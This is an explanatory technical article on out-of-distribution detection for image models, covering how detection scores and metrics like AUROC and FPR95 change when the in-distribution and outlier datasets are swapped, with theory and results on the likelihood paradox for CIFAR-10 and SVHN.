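# Why out-of-distribution detection scores change when the two datasets are swapped

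## What does it mean to swap the two datasets in an out-of-distribution test?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine learning model's training data. A model that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also sort a photograph of a house number into one of those ten kinds, sometimes with high confidence, because they are its only possible outputs. An OOD detector runs alongside the model and flags such inputs. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient with a disease that a medical network was not trained on, whom the system should ideally refer to a human expert.

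Researchers can't collect every unusual input in advance, so they test detectors by using one existing dataset to represent them. They fit the model to another, called the in-distribution (ID) dataset, whose examples the detector should accept. The dataset of unusual inputs is called the out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset, and the detector should flag its examples. The notation A→B means a test in which A is the ID dataset and B is the OOD dataset. Swapping the datasets gives B→A, in which the model is fit to B and A supplies the outliers.

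Swapping the two datasets can move a result from worse than chance to nearly perfect, and it can reverse the ranking of two methods. For example, a method that can tell house numbers from animals when trained on house numbers may fail to do so when trained on animals.

### One test from start to finish

The CIFAR-10→SVHN test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The tester first fits a model to the CIFAR-10 training images. The model may be a classifier, which learns to name the object in each picture, or a generative model, which learns how probable each picture is.

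Next the tester needs a detection score: a function that gives every input a number, where higher means more like the ID dataset. With a generative model the obvious choice is the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the input. With a classifier the simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed another option, the Mahalanobis score. It uses the classifier's internal features $f(x)$, the numbers that the network computes just before its final decision, and measures how far they lie from the nearest class mean:

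$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around those averages, which all classes share. (The formula has the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself.)

The tester then scores the CIFAR-10 test images and the SVHN test images, none of which were used to fit the model. Using the CIFAR-10 training images instead would make the comparison unfair, because a model can score an image highly just because it has memorised it. If the CIFAR-10 images mostly score higher than the SVHN images, the detector works on this pair of datasets.

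Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define the problem formally in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The network learns from a sample of one distribution, P, and the test images come from a mixture of P and a second distribution, Q. The detector must decide whether each test image came from P. It accepts images that score above a threshold and flags the rest.

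### AUROC and FPR95

Any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which covers all thresholds. The curve plots the share of ID examples that the detector accepts against the share of OOD examples that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves across its full range. Liang and colleagues also give a simpler interpretation of the area as the probability that a random ID example scores higher than a random OOD example.

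Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three OOD images, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. That makes 8 correct pairs out of 9, an AUROC of 88.9%. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling or squaring all six would not change the AUROC. A detector that scores at random gets 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rate the OOD images as more like the ID dataset than the ID test images are.

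The second common metric is FPR95, the share of OOD examples that the detector accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID examples. Three images are too few for an exact 95%, so we use a threshold of 0.4, which accepts all three ID images. It also accepts one of the three outliers, the one that scored 0.7, so FPR95 is 33.3%. Lower is better. Some papers instead report the complement, the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is 66.7% here.

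FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. If the 0.4 were 0.25, the AUROC would fall to 7 out of 9, or 77.8%, while FPR95 would double to 66.7%, because a threshold low enough to accept that image would also accept the outlier at 0.3.

Papers differ in which class they call "positive", and this changes what FPR95 measures. The definitions above make ID the positive class, as do *OpenOOD* (2022), a suite of OOD benchmarks, and Liang and colleagues. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also describes FPR95 as the share of outliers that pass as ID. But Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, make the outliers positive. Their FPR95 is the share of ID examples that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. In the altered example, a threshold that catches all three outliers also catches the ID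 image at 0.25, so the false alarm rate is 33.3%, compared with 66.7% under the other definition. Tajwar and colleagues keep ID positive and call this false alarm rate FNR@95.

Usage is still inconsistent. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, the outliers are the positive class, yet FPR95 is measured at the threshold where 95% of the ID data pass.

### What the swap replaces

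Write $s_A$ for the score that comes from a model fitted to A, and let $a$ and $b$ be random test images from A and B. Leaving ties aside, the two directions measure

$$\text{AUROC}(A \to B) = P[\,s_A(a) > s_A(b)\,]$$

$$\text{AUROC}(B \to A) = P[\,s_B(b) > s_B(a)\,]$$

Both directions use the same test images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 and SVHN has 26,032, so a test on the full sets compares the same 260 million or so pairs either way. Nearly everything else changes. The training data change from A to B, so the tester has to fit a new model. This changes the score function, even if the method has the same name. In the Mahalanobis formula, every $\mu_c$, all of $\Sigma$ and the features $f$ now come from house numbers. With MSP, the scale can also shift, because a classifier's top confidence can't fall below one divided by the number of classes. That minimum is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100,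 which has a hundred classes. The reference test set changes too. The images of B should now score higher, and the tester uses their scores to set the threshold for FPR95.

Suppose a second model, fitted to B, scores the same six images from the worked example. It gives the three B images 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the three A images 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three A scores, while the 0.6 and 0.5 are each higher than only one, so the AUROC of B→A is 5 out of 9, or 55.6%. This result could not have been predicted from the first model's scores. The directional gap is the AUROC of A→B minus the AUROC of B→A for the same method and training recipe. Here it is 33.3 percentage points.

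Renaming the positive class is a much smaller change and needs no new training. The tester keeps the model fitted to A, labels B as positive and reverses the sign of the score so that outliers score high. The AUROC becomes $P[-s_A(b) > -s_A(a)]$, which is equivalent to the first line, so the worked example still gives 88.9%. If the tester forgets to reverse the sign, the result is 11.1%, which could be mistaken for a severe failure of the detector. Renaming can change FPR95, as above, but it gives no information about B→A.

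Depending on the test design, a swap can also change the tuning data and the mix of test images. Some detectors have settings that the tester tunes on outliers, which come from the other dataset after a swap. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose the settings of their ODIN method, which rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly perturbs each input before taking the softmax score. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ID examples, so a swap in their set-up would change how many images from each dataset are tested. AUROC does not depend on that ratio, apart from sampling noise, but measures based on precision do.

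### The datasets that keep coming back

A swap requires a reversible pair, meaning two datasets that can each serve as the in-distribution (ID) dataset. Random noise, for example, can supply outliers but can't be the ID dataset for a classifier, because it has no classes to learn. The two datasets should also share an image format, or the tester has to convert one of them. Five small image collections meet these conditions easily and are often used.

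| Dataset | Content | Classes | Format | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 32×32 colour | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Natural images in finer categories | 100 | 32×32 colour | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 10 | 32×32 colour | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 28×28 greyscale | 60,000 | 10,000 |
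| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 10 | 28×28 greyscale | 60,000 | 10,000 |

The two CIFAR datasets are closely related. Krizhevsky, one of their creators, describes both as labelled subsets of a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. They have no classes in common, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some are similar, such as automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. Researchers informally call such a pair near OOD, and a pair with little resemblance, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, far OOD.

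The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset consists of pictures from Google Street View. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 531,131 "extra" images besides the usual training set. Hendrycks and colleagues give the size of the training set as 604,388 images, which is exactly the sum of the two. A model described as "trained on SVHN" may therefore have been trained on eight times as many images in one paper as in another. With the extra images included, the SVHN model is also trained on more than ten times as many images as its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

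The greyscale datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST share a format but are not equally varied. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) presents its dataset as a drop-in replacement for MNIST, with the same image size, file format and split into training and test images. The clothes have more complex shapes and textures than the digits, as *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) notes in using both sets as benchmarks.

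### How the effect came to notice in 2018

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether likelihood could serve as a detection score. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact likelihood for each image, on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They expected the SVHN images to receive lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images, but the likelihoods were systematically higher. When they swapped the datasets, training Glow on SVHN and testing it on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 images did not receive the higher likelihoods. They noted in the main text that "This phenomenon is not symmetric" and put the supporting plot in an appendix.

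In their review of related work, Nalisnick and colleagues mention a similar finding for classifiers. According to them, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) reported in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that outliers were much harder to recognise with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 than with one trained on SVHN. The same group later developed the Mahalanobis score.

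The tables in the 2017 paper show this, but Lee and colleagues never state the comparison, since their subject was a new training method and the ordinary classifier was just the baseline. With MSP as the score, that baseline has a lower AUROC on CIFAR-10→SVHN than on SVHN→CIFAR-10, by 16 points with one network design and 17 with another. The CIFAR-10 classifiers also do worse than the SVHN classifiers on every other outlier set in the same tables, including pure noise. Those other rows are not swaps, because only the ID dataset changes while the outliers stay fixed. They suggest that some of the gap comes from CIFAR-10 being hard to learn, whatever the outliers are. The accuracies also suggest this, since classifiers with the first network design label 93.8% of the SVHN test images correctly and only 80.1% of the CIFAR-10 ones. A classifier that is often unsure about its own test images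 will give many of them low confidence, which makes it easier for outliers to score above them.

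## When must the two directions give the same score, and when can they differ?

The two AUROCs can differ because, in both directions, the detector has no examples of the outliers to learn from. If it has those examples, the difference disappears.

### If the detector knows both distributions

Suppose the tester knows the probability densities of both datasets, $p_A$ and $p_B$. The best score for A→B is then the log-likelihood ratio

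$$r(x) = \log p_A(x) - \log p_B(x)$$

which is high for inputs that A produces more often than B does. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, get this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Whatever share of ID examples the tester is willing to flag by mistake, no other score catches more outliers, so no other score has a higher AUROC. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrive at the same ranking from a classifier that learns to tell A from B with unlimited data.

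For B→A, the best score is $\log p_B(x) - \log p_A(x)$, which is just $-r(x)$. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC}(B \to A) = P[-r(b) > -r(a)] = P[r(a) > r(b)] = \text{AUROC}(A \to B)$$

The best achievable AUROC is the same in both directions, whatever the datasets are. We derived this equality ourselves, as we did the other calculations below unless we name a source. Neither direction is therefore inherently harder, at least as measured by AUROC. A gap between the directions comes from detectors that fall short of the best achievable score.

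In practice, a detector has to work without one of the two densities. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that using likelihood alone amounts to replacing the missing density with that of uniform noise, meaning images with completely random pixels. Ranking inputs by $p_A(x)$ gives the same order as an ideal classifier that distinguishes A from this noise. After the swap, the detector compares B with the noise instead. Neither detector compares A with B, so there is no reason for one score to be the negative of the other.

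Switching to a different score can't fix this for every possible outlier distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that any score based on A alone does no better than guessing against some outlier distributions, because the score reduces a whole image to one number, and very different distributions can produce the same spread of numbers. In one of their examples, A is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the origin. They make the outliers by moving each sample to the diagonal line while keeping its distance from the origin. The density of A depends only on that distance, so likelihood gives an AUROC of 50%. In the reverse direction, a detector that has learned the diagonal can flag practically every sample of A, because almost none of them lie on it.

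### If both detectors rank inputs in the same order

At the other extreme, the swap changes the training data but leaves the ranking alone. Imagine a score that only measures how smooth an image is, whatever the model learned from. The values of $s_A$ and $s_B$ may differ, but if they put all inputs in the same order, then (counting ties as half)

$$\text{AUROC}(B \to A) = P[s_B(b) > s_B(a)] = P[s_A(b) > s_A(a)] = 1 - \text{AUROC}(A \to B)$$

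The two AUROCs sum to 100%, so a detector that gets 5% in one direction gets 95% in the other. The gap is 90 points even though the detector has learned nothing useful about either dataset.

For real detectors, the sum shows how much the training data matter:

$$\text{AUROC}(A \to B) + \text{AUROC}(B \to A) - 1 = P[s_B(b) > s_B(a)] - P[s_A(b) > s_A(a)]$$

The right-hand side is how much more often a B image outranks an A image after the tester refits the model on B. In the six-image example from the previous section, the two AUROCs were 88.9% and 55.6%, which sum to 144.4%. After refitting on B, the share of pairs in which the B image outranked the A image was therefore 44.4 percentage points higher.

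*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports both directions for five dataset pairs, using the likelihoods of ResFlow, a generative model similar to Glow. The two scores for each pair add up to between 101.5% and 185.8%. The three pairs that include SVHN have the lowest sums, none above 102.3%, so for them refitting hardly changes which dataset ranks higher.

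### A Gaussian example

The same thing can happen with perfect models. Let A be the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let B have the same mean but a smaller standard deviation, $\sigma$. The score is the exact log-likelihood:

$$\log p_A(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \text{const}, \qquad \log p_B(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}$$

Both scores fall as $x$ moves away from zero, so both detectors rank all inputs identically. A sample $a$ outranks a sample $b$ when it lies closer to zero. Write $b = \sigma b'$, where $b'$ is a standard normal variable. Then $a$ wins when $|a|/|b'| < \sigma$. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows the Cauchy distribution, which gives

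$$\text{AUROC}(A \to B) = P\!\left[\frac{|a|}{|b'|} < \sigma\right] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sigma$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 6.3%, and the score for B→A is the remaining 93.7%. The model of A is perfect but still fails badly because the outliers lie at the peak of its density.

When both densities are known, the best score $r(x)$ rises with distance from zero and reaches 93.7% in both directions. Likelihood therefore does as well as possible for B→A, but for A→B it ranks points in exactly the reverse of the best order.

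More dimensions make the inversion worse. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the AUROCs are 29.5% and 70.5% in one dimension, and 2.0% and 98.0% in ten independent dimensions. In ten dimensions, samples from A lie about 3.2 from the origin and samples from B about 1.6. The density of A is highest at the origin, but only about 1% of samples from A are as close to the origin as a typical sample from B.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. With that many independent dimensions, $\sigma = 0.95$ would be enough to lower the A→B score to about 0.2%. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect for real images, but it shows that a small difference in spread can add up over many dimensions.

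### Splitting the average likelihood

Images don't come from bell curves, so we need a more general way to describe what went wrong. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood into two parts, entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy of B measures how spread out and unpredictable its samples are:

$$H(B) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p_B(b)]$$

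The KL divergence measures how badly the density of A describes samples from B:

$$\text{KL}(B\|A) = \mathbb{E}[\log p_B(b) - \log p_A(b)]$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Adding the two definitions and rearranging gives the average score of the outliers under a perfect model of A:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_A(b)] = -\text{KL}(B\|A) - H(B)$$

The average score of A's own samples is $-H(A)$. Call the average ID score minus the average OOD score the mean gap, $D$. (This is different from the directional gap, which compares two AUROCs.) For A→B it is

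$$D(A \to B) = H(B) - H(A) + \text{KL}(B\|A)$$

and exchanging the letters gives the reverse direction:

$$D(B \to A) = H(A) - H(B) + \text{KL}(A\|B)$$

The entropies cancel in the sum, which is $\text{KL}(A\|B) + \text{KL}(B\|A)$. Neither term can be negative, so with perfect models the outliers can't have the higher average likelihood in both directions.

By the first equation, $D(A \to B)$ is negative only if the entropy of A exceeds the entropy of B by more than $\text{KL}(B\|A)$. An inversion can therefore occur only when the ID dataset has the higher entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that this pattern fits the known failures, which occur when the model is trained on the more complicated dataset of the pair. However, they infer the entropies from how complicated the images look. Estimating entropy for data with so many dimensions is hard, and they leave it to future work.

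Kim and Yoon tested the idea by raising the entropy of the outliers. They added random noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on either CIFAR-10 or CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 100% once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. This is decent evidence for the entropy account, but noise also changes the KL term, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

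For the Gaussian pair with $\sigma = 0.1$, we can calculate everything:

| Direction | Entropy difference | KL divergence | Mean gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −2.303 | 1.808 | −0.495 | 6.3% |
| B→A | 2.303 | 47.197 | 49.5 | 93.7% |

The second mean gap is 100 times the size of the first, but the two AUROCs still sum to 1. Both results follow because the log-likelihood under B is 100 times the log-likelihood under A, plus a constant. This scaling multiplies the mean gap but doesn't change the ranking, so the sizes of mean gaps from two different models are not comparable.

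The KL divergences are also very unequal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* that the two directions of KL can differ by any amount in general, but they give an upper limit for Gaussians that holds in any number of dimensions. If one direction is 1.808, their formula gives a maximum of 47.197 for the other, which is exactly the value for the example pair.

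### The choice of coordinates

The entropy of continuous data depends on the units. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an invertible change of representation can reorder the densities arbitrarily without losing any information about the inputs. Density rises where the new coordinates bring points closer together and falls where they move them farther apart.

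One of their transformations makes a distribution uniform. In one dimension, it replaces each $x$ by the share of the distribution that lies below it. Applying this to the Gaussian pair at $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the results drastically:

| Representation | A→B | B→A |
|---|---|---|
| Original $x$ | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| Coordinates that make A uniform | 50% | 93.7% |
| Coordinates that make B uniform | 93.7% | 50% |

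In the second row, every input has the same density under A, so the detector that uses A's density does no better than chance. The density of B in these coordinates equals $p_B(x)/p_A(x)$, which is the best possible score. The third row swaps the roles of A and B. The directional gap goes from −87.3 points to +43.7, although the samples and the information in them stay the same.

The likelihood ratio and the KL divergences don't change, because the stretching affects both densities equally. So the sum of the two mean gaps is a property of the pair of datasets, but how it divides between the two directions depends partly on how the data are represented. Images are usually represented as raw pixel values, so an argument that A→B "must" fail applies only to pixel space.

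### From averages to individual inputs

A negative mean gap doesn't guarantee an AUROC below 50%, since a few extreme scores can drag an average around. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bridge this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean. Let $\mu$ be how much higher the outliers score on average, and let $v$ be the variance of the ID scores plus the variance of the OOD scores. If $\mu$ is positive, a random outlier outranks a random ID example with probability at least $1 - v/\mu^2$. In terms of AUROC:

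$$\text{AUROC}(A \to B) \le \frac{v}{\mu^2}$$

The bound is loose. For the one-dimensional Gaussian pair at $\sigma = 0.1$ it is 204%, which is useless. In ten dimensions with $\sigma = 0.5$ it is 37.8%, while the true value is 2.0%. In 1,000 dimensions it drops below 0.4%, because $\mu$ grows linearly with the number of dimensions while the typical spread of the scores grows only with its square root. The step therefore works when the entropy difference is large and the scores within each dataset don't vary too much, which is how Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem present it.

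For perfect models, the two AUROCs always sum to at least 100%, a sharper result that doesn't rely on averages. Suppose one of two inputs $x$ and $y$ came from A and the other from B. If both densities rank the inputs in the same order, exactly one direction gets the pair right, so the pair contributes 100% to the sum. If instead $p_A$ is higher at $x$ and $p_B$ is higher at $y$, both directions are right when $x$ came from A and both are wrong when it came from B. The first case has weight $p_A(x)\,p_B(y)$, which is larger than the second's weight, $p_A(y)\,p_B(x)$. Disagreements therefore add more right answers than wrong ones, which raises the sum above 100%.

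So perfect likelihoods can't be worse than chance in both directions. The two scores add up to exactly 100% when both densities rank every pair the same way, and to more than 100% when they rank some pairs differently. If a likelihood test gave a sum further below 100% than sampling noise could explain, at least one of the fitted models would have to be wrong.

### Imperfect models and datasets that don't overlap

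Write $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{B}$ for fitted models that only approximate A and B. In Kim and Yoon's form of the equation, the mean gap gains a term for the model's error on its own dataset:

$$D(A \to B) = H(B) - H(A) + \text{KL}(B\|\hat{A}) - \text{KL}(A\|\hat{A})$$

Adding the reverse direction cancels the entropies again and leaves

$$\big[\text{KL}(A\|\hat{B}) - \text{KL}(A\|\hat{A})\big] + \big[\text{KL}(B\|\hat{A}) - \text{KL}(B\|\hat{B})\big]$$

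This sum can be negative only if one of the brackets is negative. For example, a model of house numbers would have to give animal photographs a higher average likelihood than the model trained on those photographs does. Training makes this very unlikely, so the averages should very rarely be inverted in both directions, even for mediocre models.

A more serious problem for the entropy account is that the two datasets may not overlap at all. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples. They admit that this can't be tested. But if it's true, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gives every SVHN image a density of zero, $\text{KL}(B\|A)$ is infinite, and likelihood scores 100% in both directions. Real models don't achieve this. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede the point and accept that poor model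 fit may be part of the explanation.

Even a small error in fit can reverse the ranking. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which A consists of a million equally likely images and B of 10,000 others. A model of A moves 1% of its probability to the images of B. Each B image then has probability 0.000001, while each A image has 1% less than that, so every B image scores higher than every A image. The model's average negative log-likelihood on A rises only from about 13.82 to 13.83, which would be easy to miss.

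In the reverse direction, a model of B would have to spread its misplaced probability over a million images instead of 10,000. To invert the ranking, it would need to misplace about 99% of the total, which would raise its average negative log-likelihood from 9.2 to 13.8, so the model would be obviously broken. The difference in set size is also a difference in entropy, because the entropy of equally likely images is the logarithm of their number. Even with no overlap, a small modeling error can invert the ranking when the outliers are the smaller, simpler set, but it takes a very large error when they are the larger one.

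Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument for continuous data in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways, so they occupy a thinner region of pixel space. A model can assign that region very high density but almost no probability, so the model almost never generates such images. If the outliers were the more complex dataset, high density over their region would give it a lot of probability and the model would generate them, which doesn't happen in practice.

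Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect outliers in general from ID samples alone, even if it can assume that the two distributions never overlap. The algorithm needs a further assumption, such as a minimum distance between them. The 100% score in both directions therefore applies to perfect models, and a detector won't necessarily reach it with more training data.

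### Differences that come from the metric

Everything so far concerns AUROC, which is the same in both directions when the two detectors use the same score with the sign reversed. FPR95 can still differ, because its threshold is set on the ID dataset. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the best score gives an AUROC of 93.7% in both directions. For A→B, the detector accepts inputs more than 0.063 from zero, which covers 95% of A and 53.1% of B. For B→A, it accepts inputs within 0.196 of zero, which covers 95% of B and 15.5% of A. FPR95 is therefore more than three times as high for A→B as for B→A.

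Metrics based on precision also depend on the sizes of the test sets. Precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that are actually positive, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random detector's average precision equals the share of positives in the test data.

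With ID as the positive class, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images make up 27.8% of a combined test set with the 26,032 SVHN images, so the chance level is 27.8%. After the swap, the SVHN images are the positives and the chance level is 72.2%. A detector that guesses at random therefore appears to improve by 44 points. If the outliers are the positive class instead, the chance level falls from 72.2% to 27.8% after the swap.

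Test set size also affects the precision of good detectors. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of the ID images and 10% of the outliers in both directions. Its precision is 77.6% on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 95.9% on SVHN→CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images from each dataset, precision would be 90% in both directions.

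## Why do models of image probability fail in one direction and succeed in the other?

Likelihood detectors fail badly when the training images are more complex than the outliers, and they work well when the two datasets are swapped. The Gaussian example shows that this asymmetry can occur even with perfect models, but the models researchers fit to images are far from perfect. Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from the data and how much from the models.

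### The experiment in bits per dimension

Nalisnick and colleagues tested three kinds of generative model. Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns an image into a list of random-looking numbers (the latent code) through reversible steps. Its log-likelihood is the log-density of the code plus a volume term, which measures how much the steps stretch the space around the image. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it, and its likelihood is approximate.

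They reported the likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood of an image divided by the number of values in it (784 for the greyscale datasets and 3,072 for the colour ones). A lower score means a higher likelihood. A model that gave all 256 possible pixel values the same probability would score 8 bits per dimension.

| Glow trained on | Own training images | Own test images | Outliers |
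|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The difference between 3.464 and 2.389 applies to each of 3,072 values, so it adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. This makes the average SVHN image more likely than the average CIFAR-10 image by a factor of about $2^{3300}$. Histograms of the individual likelihoods show that the whole SVHN distribution is shifted, so a few extreme images can't explain the difference.

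For the reverse direction, the appendix has histograms but no averages. The inversion disappears for both pairs.

The SVHN model encodes SVHN test images at 2.057 bits per dimension, compared with 2.389 for the CIFAR-10 model, or about 1,020 fewer bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits SVHN images worse than a model trained on them. It still assigns them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, which take many bits to encode even with the model trained on them.

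Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The PixelCNN and the VAE had the same problem on both pairs. Stopping the training early wouldn't help, because SVHN had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. The most likely input they found for the CIFAR-10 model was a plain grey image, at 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 15.773 for images of random pixels.

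### The same pairs in AUROC

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports AUROCs in both directions for Glow and for RealNVP, an earlier flow. Kamkari and colleagues report them for another flow and for a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. Both papers' AUROCs use the plain likelihood as the score.

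| A→B | Model | A→B (%) | B→A (%) | Directional gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | Glow | 5.5 | 99.1 | −93.6 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | RealNVP | 6.0 | 98.4 | −92.4 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | Flow | 6.3 | 98.7 | −92.4 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | Diffusion | 6.4 | 99.6 | −93.2 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | Glow | 13.3 | 100.0 | −86.7 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
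| Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | RealNVP | 10.8 | 100.0 | −89.2 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | Flow | 7.3 | 100.0 | −92.7 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | Diffusion | 24.0 | 99.6 | −75.6 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| CelebA→SVHN | Glow | 6.4 | 99.9 | −93.5 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | Glow | 69.1 | 52.9 | +16.2 | Kirichenko and colleagues |

The near-perfect scores for B→A are less impressive than they look. For Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two AUROCs sum to 104.6%. By the identity in the previous section, training on SVHN instead of CIFAR-10 raises the share of pairs in which the SVHN image outranks the CIFAR-10 image by only 4.6 points, from 94.5% to 99.1%. Glow usually ranks SVHN images above CIFAR-10 images whichever dataset it was trained on, which happens to be correct when SVHN is the ID dataset.

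The last row has no inversion. A Glow model trained on CelebA can partly detect CIFAR-10 images, and one trained on CIFAR-10 performs close to chance on CelebA. Two datasets with different content therefore don't always produce a large gap.

### Smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the sign of the effect with an approximation. Let $\hat p_A$ be the density of a model fitted to A. The outliers have the higher average likelihood if

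$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat p_A(b)] - \mathbb{E}[\log \hat p_A(a)] > 0$$

The first step is to replace the log-density by its second-order Taylor expansion around a point $x_0$, where $g$ is the slope and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\log \hat p_A(x) \approx \log \hat p_A(x_0) + g^\top (x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0)$$

Next, suppose that both datasets have the same mean and that $x_0$ is this mean. The first two terms then contribute equally to both averages and cancel. What remains depends only on the curvature and the two covariance matrices:

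$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat p_A(b)] - \mathbb{E}[\log \hat p_A(a)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_B - \Sigma_A)\big]$$

The means are only roughly equal. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the average values at any pixel position and colour channel differ by less than 38 on a scale from 0 to 255.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* simplifies Glow to work out $H$. Glow's steps both shift and scale the values, and the scaling makes the volume term differ between images. In ordinary Glow, this term gives SVHN its higher likelihood, since the latent-code density slightly favours CIFAR-10. Removing the scaling gives a constant-volume flow, whose volume term is the same for all images and so doesn't affect the comparison. A constant-volume flow trained on CIFAR-10 still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, so the volume term can't be the whole cause.

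Finally, they ignored correlations between pixels. With a Gaussian latent code of variance $\tau^2$, the difference becomes

$$-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \alpha_c^2\,(V_{B,c} - V_{A,c})$$

Here $V_{A,c}$ is the variance of colour channel $c$ in dataset A, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, and $\alpha_c$ comes from the model's weights.

| Dataset | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
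| SVHN | 49.6 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 68.1 |

SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel. For CIFAR-10→SVHN, the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

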